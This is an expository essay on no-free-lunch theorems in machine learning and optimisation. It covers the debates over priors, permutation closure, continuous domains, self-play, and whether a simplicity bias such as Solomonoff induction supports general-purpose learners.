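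The textbook states that, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error on this distribution is at least 1/8. This follows from the bound of 1/4 on the average error. An error can't exceed 1, so if it reached 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its average would be below 1/4.

Most of the argument comes from the counting proof. Suppose the eight kinds of oatmeal are equally common and the eater tastes four bowls at random. At least four kinds remain untried, and on those any learner is wrong half the time, averaged over all 256 targets. Untried kinds make up at least half of all bowls, so the learner's average error is at least 1/4. On at least one target, its expected error must be at least as high as this average, and so at least 1/4. A different learner, which ignores the data and always returns that target, makes no mistakes on it.

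The proof uses equal weights only to find this one target. The theorem is a worst-case claim. It shows that each learner has a bad case, but not how often anyone will meet it. The bad case may also differ between learners and between sample sizes. An eater who keeps tasting will eventually try more than half the kinds, and the theorem will then no longer apply.

A learner can fail in some situations and still be better than another learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of yes/no outcomes. For each rule Belot considers, another does well in all the same cases and in some others. No rule is best, but some are better than others, which contradicts the claim that all are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the real lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems to be the worst-case claim that there is no universal learner that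 works from data alone, since each learner fails in some situation where another would succeed.

### Guarantees from learning theory

Some guarantees in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learners generalise from samples, hold for every distribution. A standard one concerns empirical risk minimisation, in which the user specifies a class of classifiers and the algorithm returns the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the class has N members and there are n examples, the expected error is at most √(log N / 2n) above that of the best classifier in the class. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 classifiers and only 2.6 for a million.

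This is consistent with the worst-case theorem because the guarantee compares the result only with the best classifier in the class. On the distribution where the algorithm fails, every classifier in the class performs poorly, and the competing algorithm that succeeds uses one from outside the class.

Including every possible classifier in the class doesn't help, because the guarantee is then not useful until the learner has enough examples to have seen nearly every input. With forty yes/no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and the number of possible classifiers is 2 raised to that number. The guarantee then keeps the gap below one half only with more than 1.5 trillion examples, which is more than the number of inputs.

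Wolpert has two objections to treating such guarantees as reasons to prefer one algorithm whatever the prior. One is that they measure error on all inputs, not just unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the difference is often negligible. With 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million examples, the expected error on all inputs differs from the expected error on unseen inputs by less than about one in a million.

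His other objection is harder to dismiss. The guarantees fix the target and average over the data it might produce, but a practitioner has the data and doesn't know the target. Wolpert showed in 1996 that one cannot in general say that the off-training-set error is probably small because the training error is low, the training set is large and the class has a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. (This dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.)

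Suppose one of 1,000 classifiers is wrong on only 40 per cent of 10,000 training examples. If all 1,000 had a true error of one half, the chance that any of them would do this well is below 1 in 10⁸⁰. Most people would conclude that the classifier has found a real pattern, but someone who was certain beforehand that the labels were random would have to call the result a fluke and expect an error of one half on new inputs. The guarantee limits how often misleading data turn up, but what to believe after seeing the data also depends on the prior. Hardly anyone would keep the uniform prior after such a result.

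### Who has to justify what

In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert argues that anyone who fits a hypothesis to training data is relying on an assumption about the physical universe, because reasoning alone cannot connect a good fit with low error on other data. In 1996 he argued that users have no formal justification for their algorithm unless they can show that the true prior is one under which it beats guessing. He thought it was not enough to reply that the real world isn't uniform, since as many priors favour one algorithm as favour its rival.

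Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden lies with Wolpert. They argue that counting all priors equally makes the disputed assumption again, one level up. They also deny that the uniform prior is a neutral expression of ignorance. In effect, it is a firm belief that learning is impossible. If there are 1,000 untried kinds of bowl, this prior makes it more than 99 per cent certain that between 450 and 550 of them are tasty, however many bad bowls have already been tried. George Boole similarly argued in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws give no guidance about future ones.

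Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what a probability distribution over learning problems could mean. It could express degrees of belief, but philosophers and statisticians have long since given up the idea that logic singles out the uniform distribution. Wolpert seems to have physical chances in mind, since he suggests that someone who knew enough about physics and human psychology could calculate the distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that any such distribution governs the problems people meet.

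Other critics have accepted the burden. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, part of a paper on Occam's razor, starts from the premise that real-world learning tasks differ from the set of all possible tasks in ways that make Schaffer's law inapplicable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that people who use learning algorithms depend on such a broad claim. They follow the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who hold that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. The oatmeal eater may rely on the belief that smell matters in this kitchen, which is much easier to examine than the uniformity of nature.

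On their account, the user states this local assumption as a model, and the algorithm should be judged by how well it does with the model it is given. Empirical risk minimisation has a justification by this standard because it comes close to the best classifier in the user's class, whereas an algorithm that picks the classifier with the most training mistakes comes close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no conditions under which anyone has proved that the second algorithm does better with the same class, and they think it highly implausible that anyone could.

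They accept that empirical risk minimisation has a bias of its own, since it assumes that past evidence is not misleading. But they argue that this bias comes with the statement of the problem, which already assumes independent draws from one distribution. That is a fair argument within one domain, but it is weaker when a method moves to a new domain, because we cannot assume that both domains share a single distribution.

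They also concede that the model still needs a justification, which may rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, so the problem of induction remains. Their argument is persuasive against the claim that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. But Wolpert's warning still applies to someone who takes a learner with a ready-made model into an unfamiliar domain, because a learner can do well relative to a bad model and still perform poorly.

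Some learners can't be separated so clearly from their models. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new input the label of the most similar inputs in the training data, and it is unclear what its model would be. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, is a more important exception. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that such networks can typically represent almost any continuous function, so one can tell little from the class of networks about which patterns the learner favours. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find solutions that barely change when the network's weights change slightly. Someone who applies a neural network to a new domain therefore can't look up its assumptions in an explicit model, and will usually have to test it there.

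## Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Theorem 1 averages over every function from X to Y. In practice, people face much smaller sets of problems, so it matters whether algorithms also tie on those. In *The No Free Lunch and Description Length* (2001), Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed on which sets algorithms tie when every function in the set counts equally. This is known as the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem.

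### Closure under permutation

A permutation of an objective function rearranges its scores among the candidates, so each score occurs as often as before. A set of functions is closed under permutation if it contains every permutation of each of its members. According to the sharpened theorem, all search algorithms perform equally over a set of functions, on every measure that depends only on the scores obtained, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

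In the eight-function example, the three functions with a single 1 form a closed set, because moving the 1 always gives another function in the set. Every search order finds the 1 within two tries on two of these three functions. The four functions whose scores never decrease from a to c do not form a closed set, since they include 0, 0, 1 but not 0, 1, 0, which is why c-b-a could beat a-b-c on them.

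Algorithms can therefore tie on a very small set. Suppose the baker knows that exactly one of the 20 settings makes a perfect loaf and that all the others score 1. This leaves only 20 of the 95 trillion functions, but the baker still has no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the average number of tries any algorithm needs to find a good enough candidate. If n of the |X| candidates are good enough, and they could be anywhere, the average is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). The baker needs 10.5 loaves on average to find a perfect setting if there is one, and 4.2 if there are four.

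### The proof in both directions

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) proves the result without using probability. The proof uses the complete sequence of scores that an algorithm obtains when it tries every candidate. This sequence contains exactly the function's scores, in the order the algorithm found them. As in the proof of Theorem 1, two different functions never give the same algorithm the same complete sequence.

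Suppose first that the set is closed, and consider one function together with all its permutations, such as the three functions with a single 1. An algorithm turns each function into an arrangement of the scores 1, 0, 0. There are three functions and three arrangements, and no two functions produce the same arrangement, so every algorithm produces each arrangement exactly once. A closed set is made up of one or more such families, so every algorithm obtains the same collection of sequences from it.

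Now suppose the set contains a function f but lacks g, one of its permutations. An algorithm that tries the candidates in a fixed order obtains some sequence of scores s on f. Since g has the same scores in different places, another fixed order obtains s on g, and on no other function. The first algorithm therefore obtains s somewhere in the set and the second never does, so a measure that awards one point for s and nothing for any other sequence gives them different totals. For example, if we remove 0, 0, 1 from the three functions with a single 1, the order a-b-c still obtains 1, 0, 0, but c-b-a no longer does.

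This second half of the proof guarantees only that, when a set is not closed, some two algorithms differ on some measure. Igel and Toussaint say that such a set offers the possibility of a "free appetizer", not a free lunch. The measure may be one that nobody cares about. For example, the set containing just 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 is not closed, but every algorithm finds a 1 within two tries on both functions. The difference may also be tiny. If we remove a single function from the baker's 95 trillion, the set is no longer closed, but two algorithms' chances of finding a perfect loaf within five tries can differ by at most about 1 in 95 trillion.

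### How rare closed sets are

*On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) counts the closed sets. It describes each function by its histogram, which records how many candidates have each score. Two functions are permutations of each other exactly when they have the same histogram, so a closed set includes either all the functions with a given histogram or none of them. The number of histograms, H, is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|), so there are 2^H − 1 non-empty closed sets.

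With three candidates and two scores, there are four histograms, because a function can have zero, one, two or three 1s. Of the 255 non-empty sets, 15 are closed, or one in 17. With eight candidates and two scores, there are nine histograms, so 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed, a fraction of roughly 10⁻⁷⁴. For the baker, the number of closed sets has about 3,200 digits, while the number of all sets has nearly 29 trillion digits.

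A set of functions picked at random is therefore almost certainly not closed. But real problems are not picked at random, and anyone who objects to weighting all functions equally should be just as wary of weighting all sets of functions equally. Igel and Toussaint recognize this difficulty, and they use a separate argument about neighbourhoods to address the possibility that the rare closed sets are the ones that matter in practice.

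### Unequal weights

The sharpened theorem still requires every function in the set to have the same probability. In 2004, Igel and Toussaint dropped this requirement and proved that all algorithms tie under a prior if and only if each function is exactly as probable as each of its permutations. Functions with different histograms can have different probabilities. Suppose the function with no 1s has probability 0.1 and the three functions with a single 1 have probability 0.3 each. Every algorithm then finds a 1 within two tries with probability 0.6.

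So the algorithms will still tie if a prior contains a lot of information about how many good candidates there are but none about where they are. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out in 1997 that some non-uniform priors give the same result, such as when each candidate's score is drawn independently from one distribution. Igel and Toussaint's condition covers all such priors.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, stated the condition in terms of what a searcher can learn. All algorithms perform equally well exactly when, whatever scores the searcher has seen so far, every untried candidate has the same chance of each possible score. The searcher may still learn about the untried candidates as a group, but never that one is more promising than another. For example, a baker who knows that there is only one perfect setting, and has found it, knows that all the remaining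 loaves will be bad.

This is a strong condition. Streeter considers genetic algorithms, which treat candidates as strings of genes. If the condition holds, two candidates that share 98 per cent of their genes are no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2 per cent. He also imagines taking 1,000 samples from each of two families of candidates and finding average scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who accepted the condition would have to call this gap an extreme coincidence, and would have no reason to expect either family's next sample to score higher than the other's. Streeter concludes that anyone who doesn't accept such assumptions has grounds for ignoring the theorem. That seems right about the tie, but rejecting the tie doesn't tell us which algorithm is better.

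### Why neighbourhoods break closure

In most practical problems, some candidates are neighbours and others are not. For the baker, two settings are neighbours if they differ by one notch of temperature or one step of baking time. A permutation can move the scores of two distant settings to neighbouring ones. Igel and Toussaint prove that the only neighbourhood relations preserved by every permutation are the two trivial ones, in which all candidates are neighbours or none are.

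A set of functions defined by a rule about neighbours is therefore usually not closed under shuffling. Suppose the scores of neighbouring loaves never differ by more than two points. Some functions that obey this rule climb gradually from 1 to 5 across the oven's settings. Shuffling the scores of such a function can put a 5 next to a 1, which the rule forbids, so the set isn't closed. It would be closed only if every shuffle of its functions also obeyed the rule, for instance if all the scores in the set were within two points of each other.

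A limit on the number of local optima (candidates better than all their neighbours) has the same effect. If ten settings score 5 and ten score 1, a chequerboard pattern makes every 5 a local optimum. A set that contains some function with these scores but excludes the chequerboard is not closed. Igel and Toussaint add that only one part of a candidate needs to have neighbours. If the baker also had to choose among three brands of flour, which have no natural order, a limit on the jumps in score between neighbouring temperatures would still be enough.

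Structure other than smoothness can also break closure. For example, a set of problems in which neighbours always have very different scores is not closed, but staying close to a good loaf would be a mistake there. Igel and Toussaint accordingly say that their results do not measure how well any particular algorithm performs. Measuring that requires a result about a particular algorithm and a particular kind of structure. Streeter cites one by Christensen and Oppacher, who showed that a simple algorithm called SUBMEDIAN-SEEKER outperforms random search under a form of the assumption that nearby candidates tend to have similar scores.

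### The objection that real problems have structure

Many people object that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and Wolpert and Macready agree. The work on closure strengthens the objection by showing that algorithms can differ in average performance whenever the prior favours some arrangements of the same scores over others, as it does when neighbouring points tend to have similar scores.

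Wolpert and Macready reply that structure helps only someone who knows what it is and chooses an algorithm to suit it, a point they drew from the inner-product formula. They support this with a further theorem about the average over all possible priors, which Wolpert proves in his 2020 paper. With eight functions, a prior is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. If we average over all such lists with equal weight, each function has an average probability of 1/8, since nothing distinguishes one function from another. By the inner-product formula, an algorithm's average performance over all priors therefore equals its performance under the uniform prior, where all algorithms perform equally well.

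For example, within two tries, the order a-b-c fails on 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, while c-b-a fails on 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0. So a-b-c is better under every prior that makes 1, 0, 0 more probable than 0, 0, 1, and c-b-a is better under every prior that does the reverse. Each kind makes up half of all priors. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the uniform prior is "typical" rather than "pathological" for telling algorithms apart.

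The first part of the reply is correct and applies to many casual defences of general-purpose methods. The theorem about priors adds much less, because averaging over the priors gives the uniform prior, so the result is the original theorem again. A critic who rejects equal weights on functions can reject equal weights on priors for the same reason, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald do.

The word "typical" also depends heavily on those equal weights. Suppose we draw a prior at random from all possible priors over the baker's 95 trillion functions. Whichever algorithm the baker has chosen, its chance of finding a perfect loaf within five tries will almost certainly be within 0.0001 percentage points of 67.232 per cent, its value under the uniform prior. Nearly every prior drawn this way is as useless to the baker as the uniform one, because its departures from uniformity are scattered over trillions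 of unrelated functions. Priors that put even one per cent of their weight on smooth functions almost never come up. So averaging over priors comes close to assuming that there is no useful structure, which is the point in dispute.

Wolpert and Macready establish that the premise "the prior is not uniform" is too weak to support any choice of algorithm. A more specific premise can support one, even if it is simple. A baker who believes that a small change in temperature usually makes a small difference to the bread has a reason to try temperatures close to those that produced good loaves, and can check the belief by baking a few pairs of loaves at slightly different temperatures. Similarly, saying that real domains have structure is not enough to justify expecting hill climbing to work in a new domain, but saying that small changes have small effects there would be relevant.

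Wolpert and Macready also say that if practitioners know about a problem's structure but do not build it into the algorithm, the prior is "effectively uniform". This is true only of what the practitioner can justify in advance, because the algorithm's performance depends on the problems that come up. Hill climbing works well on smooth functions even if the person using it has never thought about smoothness.

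### Almost no free lunch

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002) proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem for cases where the exact theorem fails. They showed that for any function on which a search algorithm does well, there are many similar functions on which it almost certainly misses the best candidate.

Suppose a recipe has 30 yes/no choices, giving about a billion candidates, and an algorithm has time to try 1,024 of them. We can divide the candidates into about a million blocks of 1,024. The algorithm visits at most 1,024 of these blocks, so there is a block it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of visiting. If we give one candidate in that block a new top score, the algorithm still gets the same scores and makes the same choices until it enters the block. Its chance of finding the new best candidate is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

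The altered function differs from the original at only one candidate and takes hardly any longer to describe, so we can't rule out such functions just by requiring problems to be simple. But this is a worst-case result, like the one in the textbooks on learning. It shows that functions with a hidden best candidate exist, but not that they are common in practice. The algorithm also loses very little on the altered function unless only the very best candidate will do, since it still finds every good candidate it would have found on the original.

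### Continuous spaces

*Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms* (Auger and Teytaud, 2010) proved that the no-free-lunch theorem does not hold in continuous domains. In domains that are infinite but can be listed, like the whole numbers, the theorem's natural extension also fails, but all algorithms still perform equally well under some non-trivial priors.

Alabert and colleagues found ties on an interval for independent scores and for flat functions. They explain that these ties don't contradict Auger and Teytaud's theorem, because its assumptions exclude both cases. Measurability excludes the independent scores, and a condition about medians excludes the flat functions. Alabert and colleagues also found a gap in the proof, where Auger and Teytaud confuse the randomness of the function with that of the algorithm, but they accept that the theorem is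 correct.

Measurability has this effect because it allows us to integrate the function. If the scores at all points are independent, the integral over any stretch of the interval adds up infinitely many unrelated values, and their random variations cancel out completely, so the integral is fixed in advance. The integrals over all stretches determine the function almost everywhere, so hardly any randomness is left.

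Rowe and colleagues argue instead that the failure in continuous domains has more to do with probability theory than with the theorem, which they regard as a statement about symmetry. In their version, closure under permutation guarantees a tie between algorithms on sets of any size, at least if we judge performance on an infinite domain after a finite number of tries.

Alabert and colleagues reply with the example of all functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each point of an interval. A fair coin toss decides each value, except at one special point where a 0 has probability 2/3. The set of functions is closed, but an algorithm that starts at the special point is more likely to get a 0 on its first try. Both sides are right on their own definitions, because Alabert and colleagues attach probabilities to the set and the other side doesn't. Those probabilities are needed to work out how well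 an algorithm is likely to perform.

### Self-play

The last exception is self-play, in which a program plays training games against itself or a partner and then picks a strategy to use against a real opponent. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* shows that some ways of doing this are better than others even when their performance is averaged over all possible games with equal weight.

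The theorem doesn't apply here because a champion is judged by its guaranteed payoff, which is what it earns against the opponent's most damaging reply. That reply may never have come up in training, so performance no longer depends only on the scores seen there.

Their smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which gives 16 possible games. Suppose training has tested one reply to each move, and the first move earned 1/2 and the second earned 1. The first move then guarantees only 1/2. The second guarantees 1 if its untested reply also pays 1, and 1/2 if it doesn't, so its guaranteed payoff averages 3/4 over the four games that fit the results. A program that picks the second move therefore does better by 1/4 on average than one that picks the first, even against a weaker opponent who knows only some of the payoffs.

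The choice of training games matters too. Suppose there are ten moves with ten replies each, payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and time for ten training games. A program that tests all ten replies to a single move, and then chooses as well as it can, has an average guaranteed payoff of about 0.123. One that tests a single reply to each move gets about 0.100, only slightly more than the 0.091 it would get without training, because one good result reveals little about a move when nine replies remain untested.

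Wolpert and Macready's proof establishes only that the better method has a higher average, although they sometimes describe it as superior for every possible game. Suppose the tested replies gave payoffs of 0.9 for one move and 0.5 for another, and each move has one untested reply. The better method picks the first move, which is the wrong choice if the untested replies give 0.1 and 0.6 respectively.

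The advantage comes from the way the champion is judged. Weighting all payoff tables equally doesn't weight all guaranteed payoffs equally, because the lowest of several numbers tends to be low. In nine of the 16 games, both moves guarantee only 1/2, while in one game both guarantee 1. A program can use this without knowing anything about the particular game. Biological coevolution usually has no champion that must later face an opponent. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the no-free-lunch result still holds there, provided the same situation never comes up twice.

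## Whether a preference for simplicity makes a general learner possible

Knowing that the prior isn't uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. Some computer scientists believe that one further assumption does, and that it suits almost every domain: simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, call this a "universal bias" and argue that it lets a single algorithm succeed in every interesting domain. The argument runs as follows:

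1. The problems people care about have short descriptions.
2. A learner that prefers short descriptions does well on problems that have them.
3. Therefore one learner can do well in many domains.

It works only if "short" means the same thing in both premises, and it is useful only if somebody can build the learner.

### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, then

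K(x) = min {ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}.

Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a string of a million 1s, which the phrase "one million ones" describes completely. A record of a million coin tosses would probably need a description about a million bits long.

Simple objects are rare. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ programs shorter than 500 bits, so fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ objects can have a complexity below 500 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 kinds of oatmeal tasty or bad, and fewer than one in 2⁵⁰⁰ of these has a program that short. A uniform prior therefore puts nearly all its weight on labellings with no pattern to learn.

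The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, shifts the weight towards simple objects. It gives a sequence x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 50-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and M(x) is the chance that a random program prints x first. Short programs contribute most, but long ones still count for something.

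Suppose a 50-bit program can label all 1,000 kinds of oatmeal bad, while a labelling with no pattern needs about 1,000 bits. The uniform prior makes the two labellings equally likely. A prior that favours short programs gives them weights of roughly 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first is about 10²⁸⁶ times as likely as the second.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) sets out how Solomonoff induction predicts the next label. It divides the weight of the sequence with that label added by the weight of the sequence so far. Suppose the eater has tried every kind except number 618, and all were bad. Only two labellings still fit, "all bad" and "all bad except number 618". A program for the exception has to include the number, which takes about ten more bits, so "all bad" is about 2¹⁰, or 1,000, times as likely. The probability that the last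 kind is tasty is therefore about one in 1,000, whereas under the uniform prior it would still be one half.

### What the prior gives a learner

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that learners no longer tie under the Solomonoff prior. If there are enough inputs, some learner that has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of them has an expected error below 1/2 on the rest. This learner predicts "bad" whenever every label so far has been bad. This works because the all-bad labelling keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, while the share of the labellings that change only at the end shrinks towards zero. They call the result "extremely weak", because an error of 0.4999 would satisfy it.

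Their main theorem, which is more useful, concerns an algorithm that returns the simplest labelling consistent with the training data. If the training data are a small random share of a simple list of inputs, the algorithm's error on the remaining inputs is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true labelling given the inputs and m is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and a labelling that takes 500 bits to describe, this is 1 per cent. The full bound also contains constants of around 100 to 500 bits each, which could double that figure.

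This theorem holds for each labelling separately, so it needs no prior. For a labelling without a pattern, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it is useless. Wolpert's result still holds, but a learner that succeeds on simple problems need only do very slightly worse on the others. If it labelled every unseen bowl correctly on all the labellings with a complexity below 500 bits, its average accuracy on all the other labellings would have to fall below one half by less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰.

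The requirement of a random training sample matters more in practice. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of 16 inputs, the four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that has seen only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably settle on "always 0", the simplest rule that fits, and get every remaining string wrong. A learner trained on about eight strings picked by coin toss will probably find the true rule. (With so few inputs, the choice of programming language could change these results, but the effect fades with more than about 1,000.) Lattimore and Hutter think even the best algorithm is unlikely to do well without good training data.

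Someone who collects examples in one kitchen and predicts tastes in another may be like the learner that saw only strings beginning with 0. So the theorem supports retraining in each new domain, but not carrying over a trained model.

### Why search gains less

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, asked whether the same preference helps a search algorithm. They gave each objective function a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K, where K is the function's complexity. Under this weighting, algorithms differ in average performance once the search space is large enough. A function whose only good candidate is the first on the list has a shorter description than one whose good candidate is at an arbitrary position, so checking the first candidate early helps.

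The advantage is limited, however. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm, the expected number of tries needed to find the best candidate grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is because functions with a single good candidate are all fairly simple. With a million candidates, specifying the good one takes only about 20 bits, while specifying a random yes/no function takes about a million. Together, these "needle-in-a-haystack" functions keep at least a fixed share of the prior however large the search space gets. With a million candidates, every algorithm needs about half a million tries on average over these functions.

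A learner can do well on the same functions by predicting that every unseen candidate is bad. It makes at most one mistake in a million, but the candidate it gets wrong is the one the searcher is looking for. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a searcher has to divide its tries between learning about the function and testing the most promising candidate.

They warned against making too much of the negative result, because the fixed share may be tiny. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, their general bound guarantees only that the search must try at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the candidates, which is too small a share to matter in practice. But they accepted that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure how hard a function is to search, and they did not know what should replace it. Assuming that neighbouring settings make similar loaves helps the baker more than assuming that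 the oven has a short description.

### Experiments with neural networks

Neither theorem shows that real problems are simple, or that the learners people use prefer simple answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested both claims in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, first released in 2023.

Compression tests have been used to argue that real data are simple. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the data were shuffled. Trained neural networks were also used to compress the labels of images and tables. These results show conclusively that the data are not uniformly random, but nobody disputed that. They are weaker evidence that data from different domains share the same kind of structure.

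In a further experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each feature into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but these tables had no spatial structure. The networks still predicted well. A bound on their test error, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error, which suggests that a preference for simple solutions explains most of the success. The experiment did not compare the networks with methods designed for tables, so it shows that a photograph network can learn in another domain but not that it is a good choice there. The networks were also trained on each table separately, so the experiment did not test whether learning from one table helps with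 another.

They then tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 comes from (2 + i) × i, with i starting at 0. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability that GPT-3, a model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does in the Solomonoff prior. The bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest.

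Goldblum and colleagues report a preference for simplicity even in untrained language models. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from GPT-2 models with random weights and measured the shortest block that yields each sequence when repeated. The average was 98.00 bits, against 98.36 for coin tosses. With so many samples, this difference is certainly not due to chance, but it is less than half a per cent. After training on text, the average fell to between 46 and 61 bits, depending on model size. Nearly all of the preference in this test therefore came from the training data, which weakens the claim that the architecture itself supplies a general bias.

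They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT, and penalised use of the larger one. The combination matched the better of the two on CIFAR-10, with 93.9 per cent correct, and on ImageNet, with 81.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0 per cent, well above ViT's 48.1 but below GoogLeNet's 75.2. All three data sets are collections of labelled photographs, so the results are evidence that one learner can handle small and large data sets, but little evidence about different domains. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proof of concept.

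Later work gives some support to the idea that the architecture matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs, but nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general. Other researchers have used training to build in a preference for simplicity. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction, and the model TabPFN was trained in a related way on synthetic tables.

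Neural networks also handle some simple problems badly. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that models that write out their reasoning come closer to general computation.

### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what the data are simple relative to, and why we should expect the next data set to be simple too. Hume's objection applies to any answer based on past data sets.

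An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 illustrates the difficulty. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns every number unchanged, and so gives 0 for 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the same three results and gives 9 for 0. Each rule belongs to a class of 361 similar rules, so guarantees that depend on the size of the class apply equally to both and can't be used to choose between the classes.

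They answer by preferring accessible rules, meaning those that a short program can produce from the information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify the whole play, while someone who doesn't know it would need a copy. Their version of Solomonoff induction lets every program use the vantage point without counting it toward the program's length.

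They measure a predictor by its log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to what actually happened. A predictor that gives even odds on every yes/no outcome therefore loses one bit each time. Their central theorem is that, on any sequence of data, any rival's total loss can be lower than universal induction's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant. For example, a program that contains next year's sports results can predict them with much lower loss. But they also prove that no short program can be expected to create much information of this kind, and conclude that no realistic rival is substantially better.

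This guarantees only that universal induction does nearly as well as the alternatives, which may all do badly. If nothing in the vantage point bears on a new domain, universal induction may be no better than guessing there. The constant also matters, because a shortfall of 1,000 bits is as much as a predictor loses by guessing 1,000 yes/no outcomes. The title is also stronger than the theorem, which shows that universal induction is enough for this guarantee. The theorem does not show that every system that generalises must approximate universal induction, and a learner with a correct assumption about one domain can do without it.

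### Whether it only assumes another prior

Wolpert objects that work like Lattimore and Hutter's "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is a bias, but reply that it does not favour one kind of structured problem over another.

Wolpert is right about the logic. Everitt and colleagues try to justify the prior by arguing that if some unknown program generated the problem, it is natural to treat all programs alike. But this treats an even spread over programs as a neutral expression of ignorance, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticised the same reasoning in the case of the uniform prior. The argument also assumes that a program did generate the problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds it hard to evaluate the claim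 that we will only ever meet computable sequences.

Still, some assumptions are safer than others. Sterkenburg gives a bound for any predictor that mixes the forecasts of many others according to their prior weights. If one of them has weight w, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1/w) bits above that predictor's. So even if the best predictor starts with a weight of only 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits higher. Users of such a mixture have to assume that a good predictor has a reasonable weight, but they don't have to know which one it is. Most specialised methods make much stronger assumptions.

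### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which a short command prints a highly irregular labelling, and that labelling would then count as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language.

The usual reply is that the choice of language changes complexities only by a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Lattimore and Hutter expect such constants to be small for "natural" languages. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice. This is reassuring for someone with millions of observations, but little help to someone who enters a new domain with 50 examples, because a translation program of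 a few hundred bits could outweigh everything in the data.

The reply fails altogether for some systems that act. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that no similar guarantee exists for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. A bad choice of language can bias AIXI forever because it doesn't explore enough. If it starts out expecting disaster from some action, it may never try that action and so never find out that it was wrong. Adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the problem.

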